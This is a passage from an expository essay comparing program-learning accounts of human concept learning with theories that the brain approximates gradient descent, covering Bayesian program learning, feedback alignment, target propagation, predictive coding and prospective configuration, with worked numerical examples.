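BPL could also draw characters. People and BPL each produced nine new examples of an unfamiliar character, and judges who tried to tell which set came from the machine were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Judges who watched the strokes appear in order were right 59% of the time. When the task was to invent new characters in the style of a foreign alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. A network that only classifies images can't do any of these drawing tasks.

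Networks soon improved at recognition. By 2018 one had an error rate of 1.5%, but it was trained with rotated characters as extra classes and with randomly distorted images. Lake and Tenenbaum's group retrained a leading method called prototypical networks. Its error rate was 6.0% with extra rotated characters, 13.7% with the original 30 alphabets, and about 30% with only five. As of 2018, networks could match BPL's score but needed more background training.

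A large part of BPL's advantage over the neural networks was inductive bias, because its designers built in the fact that characters come from pen strokes. When they limited BPL to one stroke per character, it did slightly worse than the standard convolutional network, even though it still used Bayesian inference. Searching for the most probable program helped when the available programs resembled the way people write. BPL also learned from pen movements as well as images, while the networks had only images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Bayesian inference.

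### Causes, parts and earlier learning

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues make a broader argument from results like these. They contrast pattern recognition, in which a system learns which features predict an answer, with model building, in which it learns how the world produces what it observes. They think human thought is fundamentally model building and relies on causal models, compositionality and learning to learn.

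A causal model is a generative model whose steps resemble the real process that produces the data. A neural network can generate convincing handwritten digits through steps that have little in common with writing, whereas BPL's steps resemble the way a person writes. Causal knowledge also affects how people use concepts. Wood and banknotes both burn, but "flammable" seems more central to the concept of wood because burning matters to how we use wood.

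Compositionality means building new ideas out of existing parts. Someone who sees a two-wheeled vehicle for the first time can think of it as two wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars. They can then recognize another one, sketch a variation, or name its parts without further examples.

Learning to learn means using experience with earlier tasks to learn new ones faster. A single drawing of a character doesn't show how much other drawings of it will vary. A learner who generalizes correctly from one drawing must have learned this elsewhere, and BPL learns it from other characters. This is a reason to doubt that people ever learn much from one example alone.

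Lake, Ullman and colleagues also think that early knowledge of physics and psychology helps people learn. A person who watches an expert steer around the birds in the Atari game Frostbite can infer that the expert wants to avoid them, and so learn that the birds are dangerous without touching one. That inference requires a model of another person's goals.

A critic could reply that people have years of relevant experience, and that a network might generalize just as well with the same background. Lake and colleagues largely accept that people have this advantage. They take no firm position on whether the ingredients are innate or learned, and say that future neural networks could include them. But they doubt that training a conventional network on many related tasks would be enough. So their argument doesn't require the brain to use a learning rule other than gradient descent. They also grant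 that it has little to do with AI that isn't meant to imitate people.

### Testing program learners against people

Handwriting is a narrow domain, and the strokes are fairly easy to guess. Rule and colleagues tried a more demanding one. They gave 389 people 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers. Nearly everyone learned to repeat each element within three examples. A harder rule turned 7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6 into 0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3, and about half of the participants never worked it out. (It takes the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements.)

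Rule and colleagues' system searches for metaprograms, programs that revise other programs. It might begin by memorizing the examples and then apply operations that look for structure in them. Given "9 becomes 9, 9" and "2 becomes 2, 2", it could replace the numbers with a variable to produce "x becomes x, x". An ordinary search would have to find that rule by trying out programs. They report that their system fits human learning better than the alternatives they tested and needs orders of magnitude less search. The computation it needs to match the median person is also consistent with conservative estimates of how much thinking people had time to do.

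*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that gets its hypotheses from a large language model. Each hypothesis is an English description paired with a Python program. The prior favours short descriptions, and the likelihood comes from running the program and comparing its output with the data. The system keeps a limited set of hypotheses, and the language model generates revisions when a new example arrives. The system then reweights the hypotheses by how well they explain all the examples so far, drops weak ones and copies strong ones.

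When limited to five proposals, this system predicted people's average accuracy on 250 list rules better than the system of Rule and colleagues, which searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example. It also matched people's learning curves most closely on 70 of the 100 easier rules. These results make it more plausible that people could learn such rules by considering only a few candidates.

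People's mistakes are more informative about their learning procedure than their successes are. Exact Bayesian inference multiplies the likelihoods of the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. But order does affect people's answers. In a version of the number game, people who saw 30, 31, 33 and then 24, 21, 36, 39 tended to stick with "numbers around 30". When 31 came near the end instead, people settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31.

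A learner that keeps only a few hypotheses can make the same mistake, because it may drop "multiples of three" early and struggle to recover it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system showed this effect. The order mattered more to people when they had to remember three extra numbers during the task, and cutting the system's hypotheses from 70 to 20 had a similar result.

The same set of hypotheses can guide which questions a learner asks. In the number game, someone who has seen only 16 can decide between the two rules by asking about 10, but not by asking about 32, which both rules include. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this idea with Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. Their system chooses the arrangement with the largest expected effect on the probabilities it assigns to possible rules. As they gave it more computation, its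 fit to human players first improved and then got worse, which suggests that people fall well short of ideal reasoning here too.

But the language model that proposes the hypotheses is a network trained by gradient descent on a vast amount of human writing, which might be why its suggestions resemble people's. Piriyakulkij and colleagues answer that language models alone neither solved the list problems nor matched human behaviour on them. But on a different task, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) found across four experiments that language models fit people's behaviour at least as well as Bayesian models that search an explicit mental language. A good fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that people explicitly search over programs.

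### Byrnes's society of models

Most of this research concerns the mind rather than brain tissue. In 2020, Byrnes more boldly suggested that the cortex itself searches through generative models to explain its input. He did so in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, an essay about whether scaling up transformers could lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person). He had "very low confidence" in the essay and almost deleted it instead of posting it. In 2023 he added a notice telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with all or even most of it.

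Byrnes's introductory example is a program that recognizes handwritten digits. It has a separate generative model for each digit from 0 to 9, and it classifies an image by finding the model that best accounts for it. Byrnes notes that its mistakes seem unusually human. Each of the ten models is a neural network trained by gradient descent, so the program differs from ordinary deep learning in its inference and not in its learning rule.

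Ten models can't cover everything a person might see, so Byrnes imagined the cortex as a large set of models that can be combined. Some predict raw sensations, but most predict whether other models will be active. The model for "bird", for example, weakly predicts that "is flying" will be active too. A model for "purple jar" mostly just activates "purple" and "jar" together, which works because their predictions are compatible. The models for "stationary" and "dancing" can't be combined this way because their predictions contradict each other.

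When incompatible models are active, they compete. Byrnes compared this loosely to message passing, a method in which each part of a probabilistic model repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of its current estimates and uses the summaries it receives to revise them. Suppose "bird" and "kite" are equally probable explanations of something in the sky. "Bird" predicts flapping with probability 0.8, and "kite" with probability 0.1. If a lower-level model detects flapping, the message it passes up multiplies the probability of "bird" by 0.8 and that of "kite" by 0.1. Once the two are rescaled to sum to 1, "bird" rises to 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, and can then send out stronger predictions about a beak or feathers.

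Byrnes claimed four advantages for this kind of processing. The first is that results improve with more time. A person can stare at a picture for a minute before suddenly seeing a camouflaged animal, and a search through models can likewise continue until one fits. This is an advantage over a network that performs a fixed number of steps, but other kinds of search have it too.

He also argued that generative models are easier to learn than models that go straight from a problem to its answer. Calculating what a given arrangement of lenses and lasers will do is fairly simple, but learning to go directly from "a microscope with higher resolution" to the right arrangement is much harder. A person can instead imagine arrangements and test them. After solving a problem this way, they can remember the solution and produce it quickly next time.

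The third advantage is sample efficiency, along with better generalization to unfamiliar situations. Byrnes's example is learning about quantum capacitance from a textbook. The reader assembles the idea from familiar pieces and discards versions that conflict with the physics they already know. Few versions remain, so the reader needs few examples. Byrnes adds that people spend years building the models that make this possible, and he doesn't count those years. This is a large exclusion, since some of his opponents think those years explain the difference.

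Finally, a society of models could support planning and reasoning about what might have happened. Planning means searching for a model in which the goal comes true, which is almost the same operation as searching for a model that fits sensory input. One model can also call another, and the result can determine which model is called next. This allows slow, step-by-step deliberation.

Byrnes thought these features were plausibly essential to general intelligence, though he wondered whether he was just assuming that other intelligences must resemble ours. He also predicted several limits on transformers, but transformers have changed a great deal since then. Even if all four advantages are real, they show why such a system would be useful, but they aren't evidence that the cortex is one.

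### The problem of search

The most serious objection to program inference is that there are too many programs to search. Rule and colleagues call this the hard problem of search. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length. The program for repeating each element takes around 15 symbols, and with 20 primitives there are about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ sequences of that length. A computer that checked a million per second would need about a million years. Many of these sequences aren't valid programs, but the number of valid ones also grows exponentially.

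Small changes in a neural network's weights usually cause small changes in the loss, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. Programs generally don't have one. Changing a single symbol can turn a nearly correct program into nonsense, and the failure may not show what to change next.

One reply is that the learner reuses pieces of old programs. If it already has an operation for repeating an element and another for applying an operation to a whole list, the same rule might take only three symbols, and 22 primitives form only 10,648 sequences of that length. Reuse therefore makes new programs more probable and easier to find.

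Another reply is that a network can learn to make good guesses. Lake, Ullman and colleagues describe this as amortized inference, in which the system does much of the computation during training and can then solve each new problem quickly. One way to do this is the wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton and others published in 1995. It trains a generative network, which maps hidden causes to data, together with a recognition network, which maps data to guesses about the causes.

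In the wake phase, the recognition network infers causes from real data, and the algorithm adjusts the generative network to make those data more probable given those causes. In the sleep phase, the generative network samples causes at random and generates simulated data from them. The algorithm then trains the recognition network to recover the causes from the simulated data, using the sampled causes as the correct answers.

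A program learner can do something similar. It can sample programs from its prior, run them, and train a network to guess each program from its output. Given a real problem, the network suggests a few likely programs, and the system chooses between them using the likelihood and prior. The system can reject a bad suggestion, but it can't choose a good program that was never suggested. The training problems may also be a poor guide to real ones if the prior is wrong.

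There is some evidence that people amortize, reusing parts of their earlier inferences. This reuse should lead to related errors on different problems, and Lake, Ullman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman that found correlations of this kind in people. They also suggest that people sometimes have no clever solution to the search problem. Children take years to develop some concepts, and scientists can take far longer to find a new theory, as one would expect if the search were hard for them too.

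Learned proposals don't remove the difficulty entirely. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) reports that a search guided by a language model learned list rules about as well as people, but the quality of the hypotheses and the work of refining the programs still limited it. Better proposals also leave less for the search to do. If a network almost always suggests the right program first, most of the intelligence is in the network, and the explanation starts to look like deep learning with a checking step.

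### Primitives and levels of explanation

Program learners also depend on primitives that researchers choose. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. "Numbers around 30" is brief in English but awkward to express in a language with only addition and multiplication. A researcher who knows which rules people find easy can, even unintentionally, choose primitives that make those rules short.

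This problem affects the experiments above. BPL had the idea of a pen stroke built in. Rule and colleagues chose list problems that mostly emphasize the reasoning techniques their system can exploit, so some of its advantage may come from the choice of problems. They describe the work as a case study of one plausible set of primitives, not an inventory of the mind.

Lake and colleagues suggest that a more advanced BPL could learn its causal structure rather than start with it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reduce the need for special primitives by using ordinary English and Python. This makes their system much more flexible, but it relies on knowledge that people put into the text and code its language model was trained on. A child has no such body of text and code, so we would still need to explain how the child's first primitives arise.

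The last objection is that the equations may describe what the mind computes without describing how. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The number game calculation gives the best answer to a problem. People who give roughly that answer could be comparing explicit hypotheses or using a learned shortcut that gives similar results. The small transformers that Agarwal and colleagues trained came very close to exact Bayesian predictions without being given hypotheses to compare.

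Rule and colleagues place their claim between a description of the problem learners solve and a description of the procedure they use. They propose a type of mental representation and assume a serial search with a limited number of steps, but they don't commit to a particular search algorithm. The order effects in the number game are more direct evidence about the procedure, because they count against exact Bayesian inference and fit a procedure that tracks a few hypotheses at a time. But that procedure might describe conscious guessing in adults, which wouldn't explain how the cortex recognizes a cup.

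Theorists have proposed ways neural circuits could sample hypotheses, and recordings may eventually show whether real circuits do. In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum suggested scanning people's brains as they first see a new character, to look for activity in the premotor cortex, an area that helps plan movements, with the same structure as the strokes in a BPL program.

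## The case that the brain approximates gradient descent

However the mind represents what it knows, learning has to change synapses. A short argument suggests that any reliable way of changing them must have something in common with gradient descent. If a learner changes its weights by a small amount Δw, its loss L changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ ∇L · Δw

Here ∇L is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying each weight's slope by that weight's change and adding up the results. If the loss falls, the sum is negative. This means the learner has moved at an angle of less than 90° to the direction of steepest descent, so part of its movement was down the gradient. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* that if learning succeeds, the brain's parameters must by definition have changed in a direction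 that reduces error.

The argument holds only for small steps, and learning from a single burn not to touch a stove may not be a small step. It also assumes that the brain is lowering some unspecified loss. Even where the argument applies, its conclusion is weak, because half of all possible directions lie within 90° of steepest descent. Even the random trial and error that one of Lagerros's readers suggested would meet that condition.

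### Why random changes are too slow

A learner can change all its weights at once and check whether the loss fell, instead of testing one weight at a time. This method, which Marblestone and colleagues call parallel perturbation, needs far fewer runs per update, but its estimates of the gradient are noisy.

The two-weight network from earlier shows why. It starts with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, where the true slopes are −2 and −0.5. Raising both weights by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.025, which gives an estimated slope of −2.5 for each. Raising w1 and lowering w2 by the same amount lowers the loss by about 0.015, which gives estimates of −1.5 for w1 and +1.5 for w2, the second of which has the wrong sign. Averaging the two trials gives the true slopes, but on any single trial the estimate for each weight includes the effect of the other.

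With N weights of similar importance, the noise in each estimate is about √N times the size of the signal, so averaging the noise down to the signal's size takes about N trials. With 10¹⁴ synapses and one trial per second, that would take about three million years. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, saw a mild form of this problem in a small simulated network. A rule that sent every neuron the same reward learned slowly on a task where backpropagation reduced the loss quickly.

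The claim worth arguing about is that the brain estimates the gradient efficiently. Each neuron would need to get some information about its own contribution to an error without requiring millions of trials.

### The objections to backpropagation

Backpropagation provides such an estimate, but neuroscientists have long doubted that a brain could run it. The best-known objection is that the feedback weights would have to match the forward ones, which Stephen Grossberg named the weight transport problem. Francis Crick pointed out that backpropagation seems to require information to travel rapidly backwards along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. Axons carry material backwards far too slowly for this.

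Another objection is that backpropagation separates the forward and backward passes. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* points out that neurons in backpropagation must wait for errors from later layers before they can adjust their synapses, and that these errors change the weights without directly affecting the neurons' activity. In the cortex, signals travel in both directions all the time, and feedback does affect activity.

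Errors can also be negative, while a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. A neuron either fires or doesn't, and this jump has no useful slope for gradient descent to use. Finally, engineers often train networks on labelled examples, but nobody gives a child's visual cortex the correct output for each image.

### Random feedback

The feedback weights do not need to be very precise. In 2016, Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the backward copies of the forward weights with fixed random numbers, a method they called feedback alignment.

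Suppose the feedback connection in the two-weight network has a strength of 1, although w2 is 2. The error at the output is still −1, so the middle unit receives −1 instead of −2. With a step size of 0.1, w2 rises to 2.05 as before, but w1 rises only to 0.6. The output becomes 0.6 × 2.05 = 1.23. This is less than the 1.435 that backpropagation reached in one step, but the output still moves toward the target.

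It helps here that the feedback weight has the same sign as w2. With a feedback weight of −1, the first step lowers w1 to 0.4 and the output to 0.82. At the fourth step w1 becomes negative, which makes the middle unit's activity negative too, so the ordinary rule for w2 starts to lower w2. After eight steps the output is about −1.9. At the twelfth step w2 becomes negative, matching the sign of the feedback weight, which has stayed fixed. After 15 steps the output is 1.98, almost on target.

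The same thing happens in larger networks. Information about the random feedback weights builds up in the early forward weights, alters the activity there, and so influences how the later weights change. The teaching signals start at about 90° to those of backpropagation, so they are useless at first. The angle then shrinks, though it never reaches zero. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, feedback alignment got 2.1% of the test images wrong and backpropagation 2.4%. When the researchers removed half of the forward and feedback connections at random, feedback alignment's error rose only to 2.4%.

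This doesn't work equally well in every network. Galloni and colleagues built a network with separate excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to fire. The connections between its layers were all excitatory, so the signs of the forward and feedback weights matched from the start, and the two sets of weights started 45° apart. But when they kept the feedback weights fixed, the two sets became less aligned during training.

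In sign symmetry, the feedback weights have the same signs as the forward weights but not the same sizes. Etter reports that it has sometimes come close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A brain's feedback weights could therefore be far from an exact copy of its forward weights, though random ones may not be enough.

### Targets and changes in activity

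Target propagation sends back a desired activity instead of an error. The feedback connections learn to reverse the forward ones, mapping an output to the middle activity that would have produced it. In the two-weight network, the middle activity is half the output, so a desired output of 2 gives the middle unit a target of 1. Its activity is 0.5, so w1 should increase.

If the feedback has learned the reversal imperfectly, it can push the network away from a correct answer. Suppose it multiplies by 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the network already produces the right output of 2 from a middle activity of 1. The feedback would then set the middle unit a target of 1.2. Difference target propagation sends both the target output and the actual output through the feedback, and changes the middle unit's activity only by the difference between the two results. Here both results are 1.2, so the middle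 unit stays at 1. According to Etter, a version that trains the feedback connections better comes increasingly close to backpropagation on image classification.

Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagation and the brain*, take a similar approach, in which the cortex represents errors as changes in activity. (Geoffrey Hinton, one of the co-authors, later came to doubt that the brain does this.) Suppose something nudges the output of the two-weight network from 1 to 1.1, a tenth of the way to its target. Through a feedback connection of strength 2, the nudge raises the middle unit's activity by 0.2. Each synapse then changes by the activity of the sending neuron times the change in the receiving neuron's activity:

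- w1 changes by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2
- w2 changes by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

These are exactly the changes that backpropagation makes with a step size of 0.1. The method also handles signed errors, because a firing rate can fall as well as rise without becoming negative. It still needs feedback weights that at least roughly match the forward ones, so it has to be combined with one of the methods above.

Changes in activity also offer an answer to the problem of spikes. If a neuron's spikes are treated as noisy evidence of an underlying firing rate, a synapse could estimate the change in the receiving neuron's rate from how much that neuron fires just before and just after an incoming spike. This looks a lot like spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the order and timing of two neurons' spikes determine how the synapse between them changes. The estimate would be very noisy, but gradient descent tolerates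 noise that doesn't push consistently in one direction, and engineers sometimes add noise to help networks generalize.

The world can supply the right answers in place of a teacher. A network can predict one part of an image from the rest, a sound from a sight, or the next moment from the present one, and compare its prediction with the actual input. Language models learn this way from unlabelled text. This answers the objection for perception, where there is always something to predict. The target is less clear for a skill such as arguing a case, where nothing afterwards shows what one should have said.

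### Dendrites and bursts

These methods still need a place in the neuron to keep the error separate from the input. Galloni and colleagues' algorithm, dendritic target propagation, keeps the error in the apical dendrites.

While the network processes an image, feedback from the layer above excites each apical dendrite. Nearby inhibitory neurons learn to predict and cancel this excitation, so the dendrite is quiet. A teaching signal then nudges the output neurons towards the right answer. This changes the feedback to the layer below, but the inhibitory neurons there haven't learned to predict the change. If excitation rises from 1.0 to 1.2 while inhibition stays at 1.0, the remaining 0.2 is the neuron's error signal. It determines how the neuron's input synapses change, and it slightly raises the neuron's firing, which passes the signal on to the next layer down.

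They tested this on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 500 excitatory neurons each and one image at a time. The network worked poorly when the connections onto the dendrite-targeting inhibitory neurons were fixed at random strengths, and much better when those neurons learned too. So the inhibitory cells have to learn to predict well, a claim experimenters can check.

The researchers also tried several rules for changing the input synapses. One, behavioural timescale plasticity, is based on recordings from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. It sometimes changed weights in the opposite direction to backpropagation, yet the network classified images about as well as one that used a rule designed to follow the gradient. Another rule, called BCM, depends on the receiving neuron's activity but uses no error signal. Its changes were almost at right angles to the gradient, and accuracy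 fell. Both results fit the small-step argument. A rule can differ from the gradient at many individual synapses and still work, as long as its combined changes reduce the error.

This network doesn't need a separate set of signals for its backward pass, but it still settles on its response to an image before the teaching signal arrives. Other researchers have proposed that neurons send the response and the teaching signal at the same time by using bursts, which are several spikes in quick succession. In these models, input near the cell body determines how often a neuron fires, and input to the apical dendrite determines how many of those firings are bursts. Forward synapses respond mainly to regular spikes, while feedback synapses respond mainly to bursts. A synapse could then strengthen when there are more bursts than usual and weaken when there are fewer.

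Galloni and colleagues think this approach could complement theirs. But they note that nobody has shown whether it still works if synapses can't switch between excitatory and inhibitory, or if the model's synapses separate the two kinds of signal only as well as real ones do. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) uses a different arrangement, with one population of pyramidal cells for representing things and another for errors.

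These models all show that something close to backpropagation is possible with fairly realistic parts. They can't show that the brain does it, and because so many different designs work, it is harder to guess which one, if any, is right.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding uses prediction errors to explain both perception and learning. In the version that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed for the visual cortex in 1999, higher areas send predictions down to lower areas, and the lower areas send back the prediction errors. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, explain that these errors quickly change the brain's current estimate of what is out there, which is inference, and slowly change the synapses, which is learning. The estimate at each level combines predictions from above with evidence from below, and gives more weight to whichever is more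 reliable. This is a form of Bayesian inference.

For learning, one can use the same idea in a network that goes from an input to a desired output. Call the middle unit's activity h. In an ordinary network h is always w1·x. In a predictive coding network it can differ from that value, at a cost. The total cost, called the energy, is

E = ½(h − w1·x)² + ½(t − w2·h)²

where t is the target output. The first term measures how far the middle unit is from what the input predicts, and the second how far the target is from what the middle unit predicts.

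With the usual starting values, h is 0.5 and the energy is 0.5, all of it at the output. The network holds the input at 1 and the output at its target of 2, and h moves to the value that minimizes the energy, which is 0.9. The error is then 0.4 at the middle unit and 0.2 at the output, and the energy is 0.1. The weights change only after h has settled. Each changes by the step size times the error at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. With a step size of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04, and w2 by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018.

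Every quantity in the rule is available near the synapse, so the network doesn't need a separate backward pass. It does need matching forward and feedback weights. The rule changes both weights in a pair by the same amount, so weights that start out equal stay equal. If synapses also gradually decay, weights that start out different should become more alike, because their initial values fade and the shared changes remain.

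### Letting activity settle first

Researchers have known for some time that predictive coding can closely imitate backpropagation if the activity hardly changes before the weights do. They usually treated the change in activity as a nuisance and tried to limit it. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that this change is an advantage. Under the principle they call prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity more likely next time.

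Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound and continue to expect the smell. Suppose that a single middle unit connects the sight to both expectations, and that all three weights are 1. With simple linear units and the step size of 0.2 that Song and colleagues use, one step of learning has these effects:

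| | Expected sound (target 0) | Expected smell (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation weakens the connection from the sight to the middle unit, which also reduces the expectation of salmon. Later steps would correct this mistake, but a bear that visits the river in the meantime might not fish. With prospective configuration, the middle unit's activity first falls to 2/3. Since 2/3 is too low for the smell, this exposes the coming error, and the network strengthens the connection to the smell to compensate. Prospective configuration corrects the sound more slowly than backpropagation, but it does much less damage to the smell prediction for each unit of progress on the sound.

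Song and colleagues compared the two methods on a wide range of tasks, using the best step size for each. Most of the tasks used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. Prospective configuration did better when the network learned from one image at a time, when it had few examples per category, and when it alternated between two sets of five categories. Its advantage in image classification was largest when the experimenters regularly shuffled the meanings of half the outputs. It also did better with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and on three simple control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart.

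The networks were mostly small, typically with 32 units in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues explain that they chose small networks because the best ones for Fashion-MNIST are so large that they exceed 95% accuracy whichever learning rule they use, which would have left nothing to compare. That is a reasonable way to study learning rules, but it implies that the advantage can disappear when a network has units to spare, and the cortex has many units.

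They also used the method to explain two earlier experiments on people. In the first, 24 people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. The force went one way when the background was blue and the opposite way when it was red. After a break without any force, participants had a single trial, which sometimes paired a red background with the force that used to go with blue. That trial changed how they later responded to blue backgrounds, even though its own background was red. They seem to have inferred from the force that they were in the "blue" situation.

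A small predictive coding network reproduced this. The familiar force partly activated the network's middle unit for the blue situation, so the unit's outgoing connections could change. In the backpropagation network, that unit stayed inactive, so none of its outgoing connections changed.

In the second experiment, 16 people chose between two options while a scanner recorded their brain activity. One option was more likely to pay than the other, and the two occasionally swapped. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, activity followed the reward people expected. When they lost and then switched to the other option, the activity went up, which suggests that losing on one option had raised the reward they expected from the other. The predictive coding network showed the same pattern, but the backpropagation network didn't.

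In both cases the researchers adjusted the settings of each network to fit the data as well as possible, so the comparison didn't favour one rule in that respect. But the backpropagation networks were at a disadvantage because they were feedforward, so the outcome of a trial could change their weights but not their activity. Gradient descent could train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, to take the outcome as an input and use it to identify the situation. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people infer the situation from feedback before they learn from it, and weaker evidence about how their synapses change.

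Song and colleagues describe prospective configuration as a fundamentally different principle from backpropagation. It does differ from backpropagation, but I think it is better to call it a relative of gradient descent than an alternative to it. In the two-weight network, the energy that remains once h has settled is the ordinary loss divided by 1 + w2², which is 0.5/5 = 0.1. The weight changes of 0.04 and 0.018 are exactly one step of gradient descent on that energy. It is zero when the ordinary loss is zero, but its slopes elsewhere are different.

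More generally, the weights in a predictive coding network descend the energy left after the network settles. Song and colleagues also note that if the weights change during the first few steps of settling, the changes equal those of backpropagation, and that they become prospective later. If the brain learned like this, it would have a useful improvement on standard deep learning that researchers already understand well enough to program, unlike the undiscovered algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

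### How well these rules scale

The brain is very large, so a theory of how it learns ought to work in large networks. So far, none of the more biologically realistic learning rules has matched backpropagation at that scale. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveyed many kinds of neural network and found that designs for processing information have become much more varied, but the largest successes still come from backpropagation and methods closely derived from it.

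In *Diffusing Blame*, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) report results for two rules that send output errors straight to every hidden layer. Direct feedback alignment sends them through fixed random weights. Error diffusion, a cruder rule, assigns each hidden unit to one output and gives it that output's error. The researchers used error diffusion in networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory connections, but their direct feedback alignment networks had no such restriction.

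On MNIST, error diffusion reached 96.7% accuracy and direct feedback alignment 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, they reached 61.7% and 69.1%, both far behind backpropagation, which can exceed 95% with a well-designed network. Error diffusion also used about 32 million parameters, four times as many as direct feedback alignment. Subtracting the average error for each category barely mattered on MNIST but raised accuracy by 47.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Many of these methods have good results only on handwritten digits, which are weak evidence that they would work on harder problems.

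The results were more mixed when the networks learned from rewards. HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid are simulated bodies that have to learn to move, and Craftax is an open-ended game of exploration and survival. These are the average final scores:

| Task | Backpropagation | Error diffusion, separate excitation and inhibition | Error diffusion, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,520 | 5,494 | 3,498 |
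| Ant | 6,740 | 6,891 | 7,616 |
| Humanoid | 8,478 | 6,670 | 9,804 |
| Craftax | 27.0 | 20.9 | 23.0 |

With only five runs of each, many of these differences could be due to chance. But restricted error diffusion's lead on HalfCheetah was statistically significant, as was backpropagation's lead over the unrestricted version on Craftax. Direct feedback alignment did worst on Craftax, with 19.8. Rough information about which output was wrong seems to be enough for learning some kinds of movement, but not for a long and complicated game.

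The scaling gap may mean that these rules are poor approximations, in which case the brain must use a better one or do something else entirely. Or it may reflect the hardware the rules run on. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's AI chips are designed for large batches of identical calculations, which suits backpropagation but not small local updates. A predictive coding network also has to settle before each weight change. This typically took about 60 steps in Song and colleagues' simulations, whereas a physical circuit could settle by itself. Song and colleagues cite a newer version that changes the weights at every step and runs about as fast as backpropagation.

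Hardware can explain why a method is slow, but it doesn't so easily explain why a network is less accurate after training. I think the CIFAR-10 results are real evidence that those rules aren't complete accounts of the cortex. They are weaker evidence against the general claim that the brain approximates gradient descent, since sign symmetry and the better forms of target propagation come much closer to backpropagation.

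### Errors that come to light later

Everything so far concerns an input and an output that are present at about the same time, but they are often separated by a delay. A cook who adds too much salt may not find out until dinner, after doing many other things that could have ruined the soup.

Engineers handle this with backpropagation through time. They store the activity of every unit at every moment, and when an error appears, they send it backwards through the stored moments as if each were another layer. A network that updates 100 times a second would have to keep 6,000 past values for each unit to learn from the last minute. In 2020, Lillicrap and colleagues said it was much harder to see how the cortex could do this than how it could do ordinary backpropagation.

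Proponents suspect that the brain uses approximations to gradient descent. One is an eligibility trace, a temporary chemical mark left on a synapse when it is active. The synapse changes only if a teaching signal arrives before the mark fades. The behavioural timescale plasticity that Galloni and colleagues modelled works this way, and it can change synapses that were active up to about five seconds before the signal. Such a trace could connect a movement with a stumble, but not the salt added during cooking with the taste of the dinner. It also marks every recently active synapse, including those that had nothing to do with the error.

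Another possibility is that fast, temporary changes in synapses store recent patterns of activity. When an error appeared, the cortex could retrieve the relevant pattern and learn from it without going back through every moment in between. The cook tastes the soup, remembers adding the salt, and learns as though the two had happened together. This could work over much longer gaps, but the brain would have to retrieve the right memory, which is itself a credit assignment problem.

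Transformers avoid some of this difficulty because they keep a long stretch of past input available and can compare any part of it with any other. As Rao and colleagues point out, this requires storing and processing a huge number of past inputs, which a brain presumably can't do in the same way. EBRAINS describes one attempt to do without this stored record, a theory of real-time learning in the cortex. But the claim that the brain approximates gradient descent has much less detailed support for learning across delays of minutes or hours than for recognizing a digit.

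## The case that the difference lies outside the learning rule

Most of the learning rules that neuroscientists have proposed for the cortex work by reducing some loss, but they don't specify where that loss comes from. Some researchers think the source of the loss matters more than the rule, and that evolution gave the brain its advantage through something other than the rule, such as its goals or initial wiring. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, has come to think that the brain's learning rule does differ from backpropagation but may well be worse.

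### Evolved cost functions

Marblestone and colleagues proposed in 2016 that different brain areas minimize different cost functions at different ages. They were responding to a problem with general-purpose learning. A learner that looks for patterns in unlabelled experience won't necessarily learn what an animal needs to know, in the order it needs to know it. Evolution could solve this by finding a sequence of cost functions, each preparing the brain for the next, so that the animal can learn from a small amount of experience.

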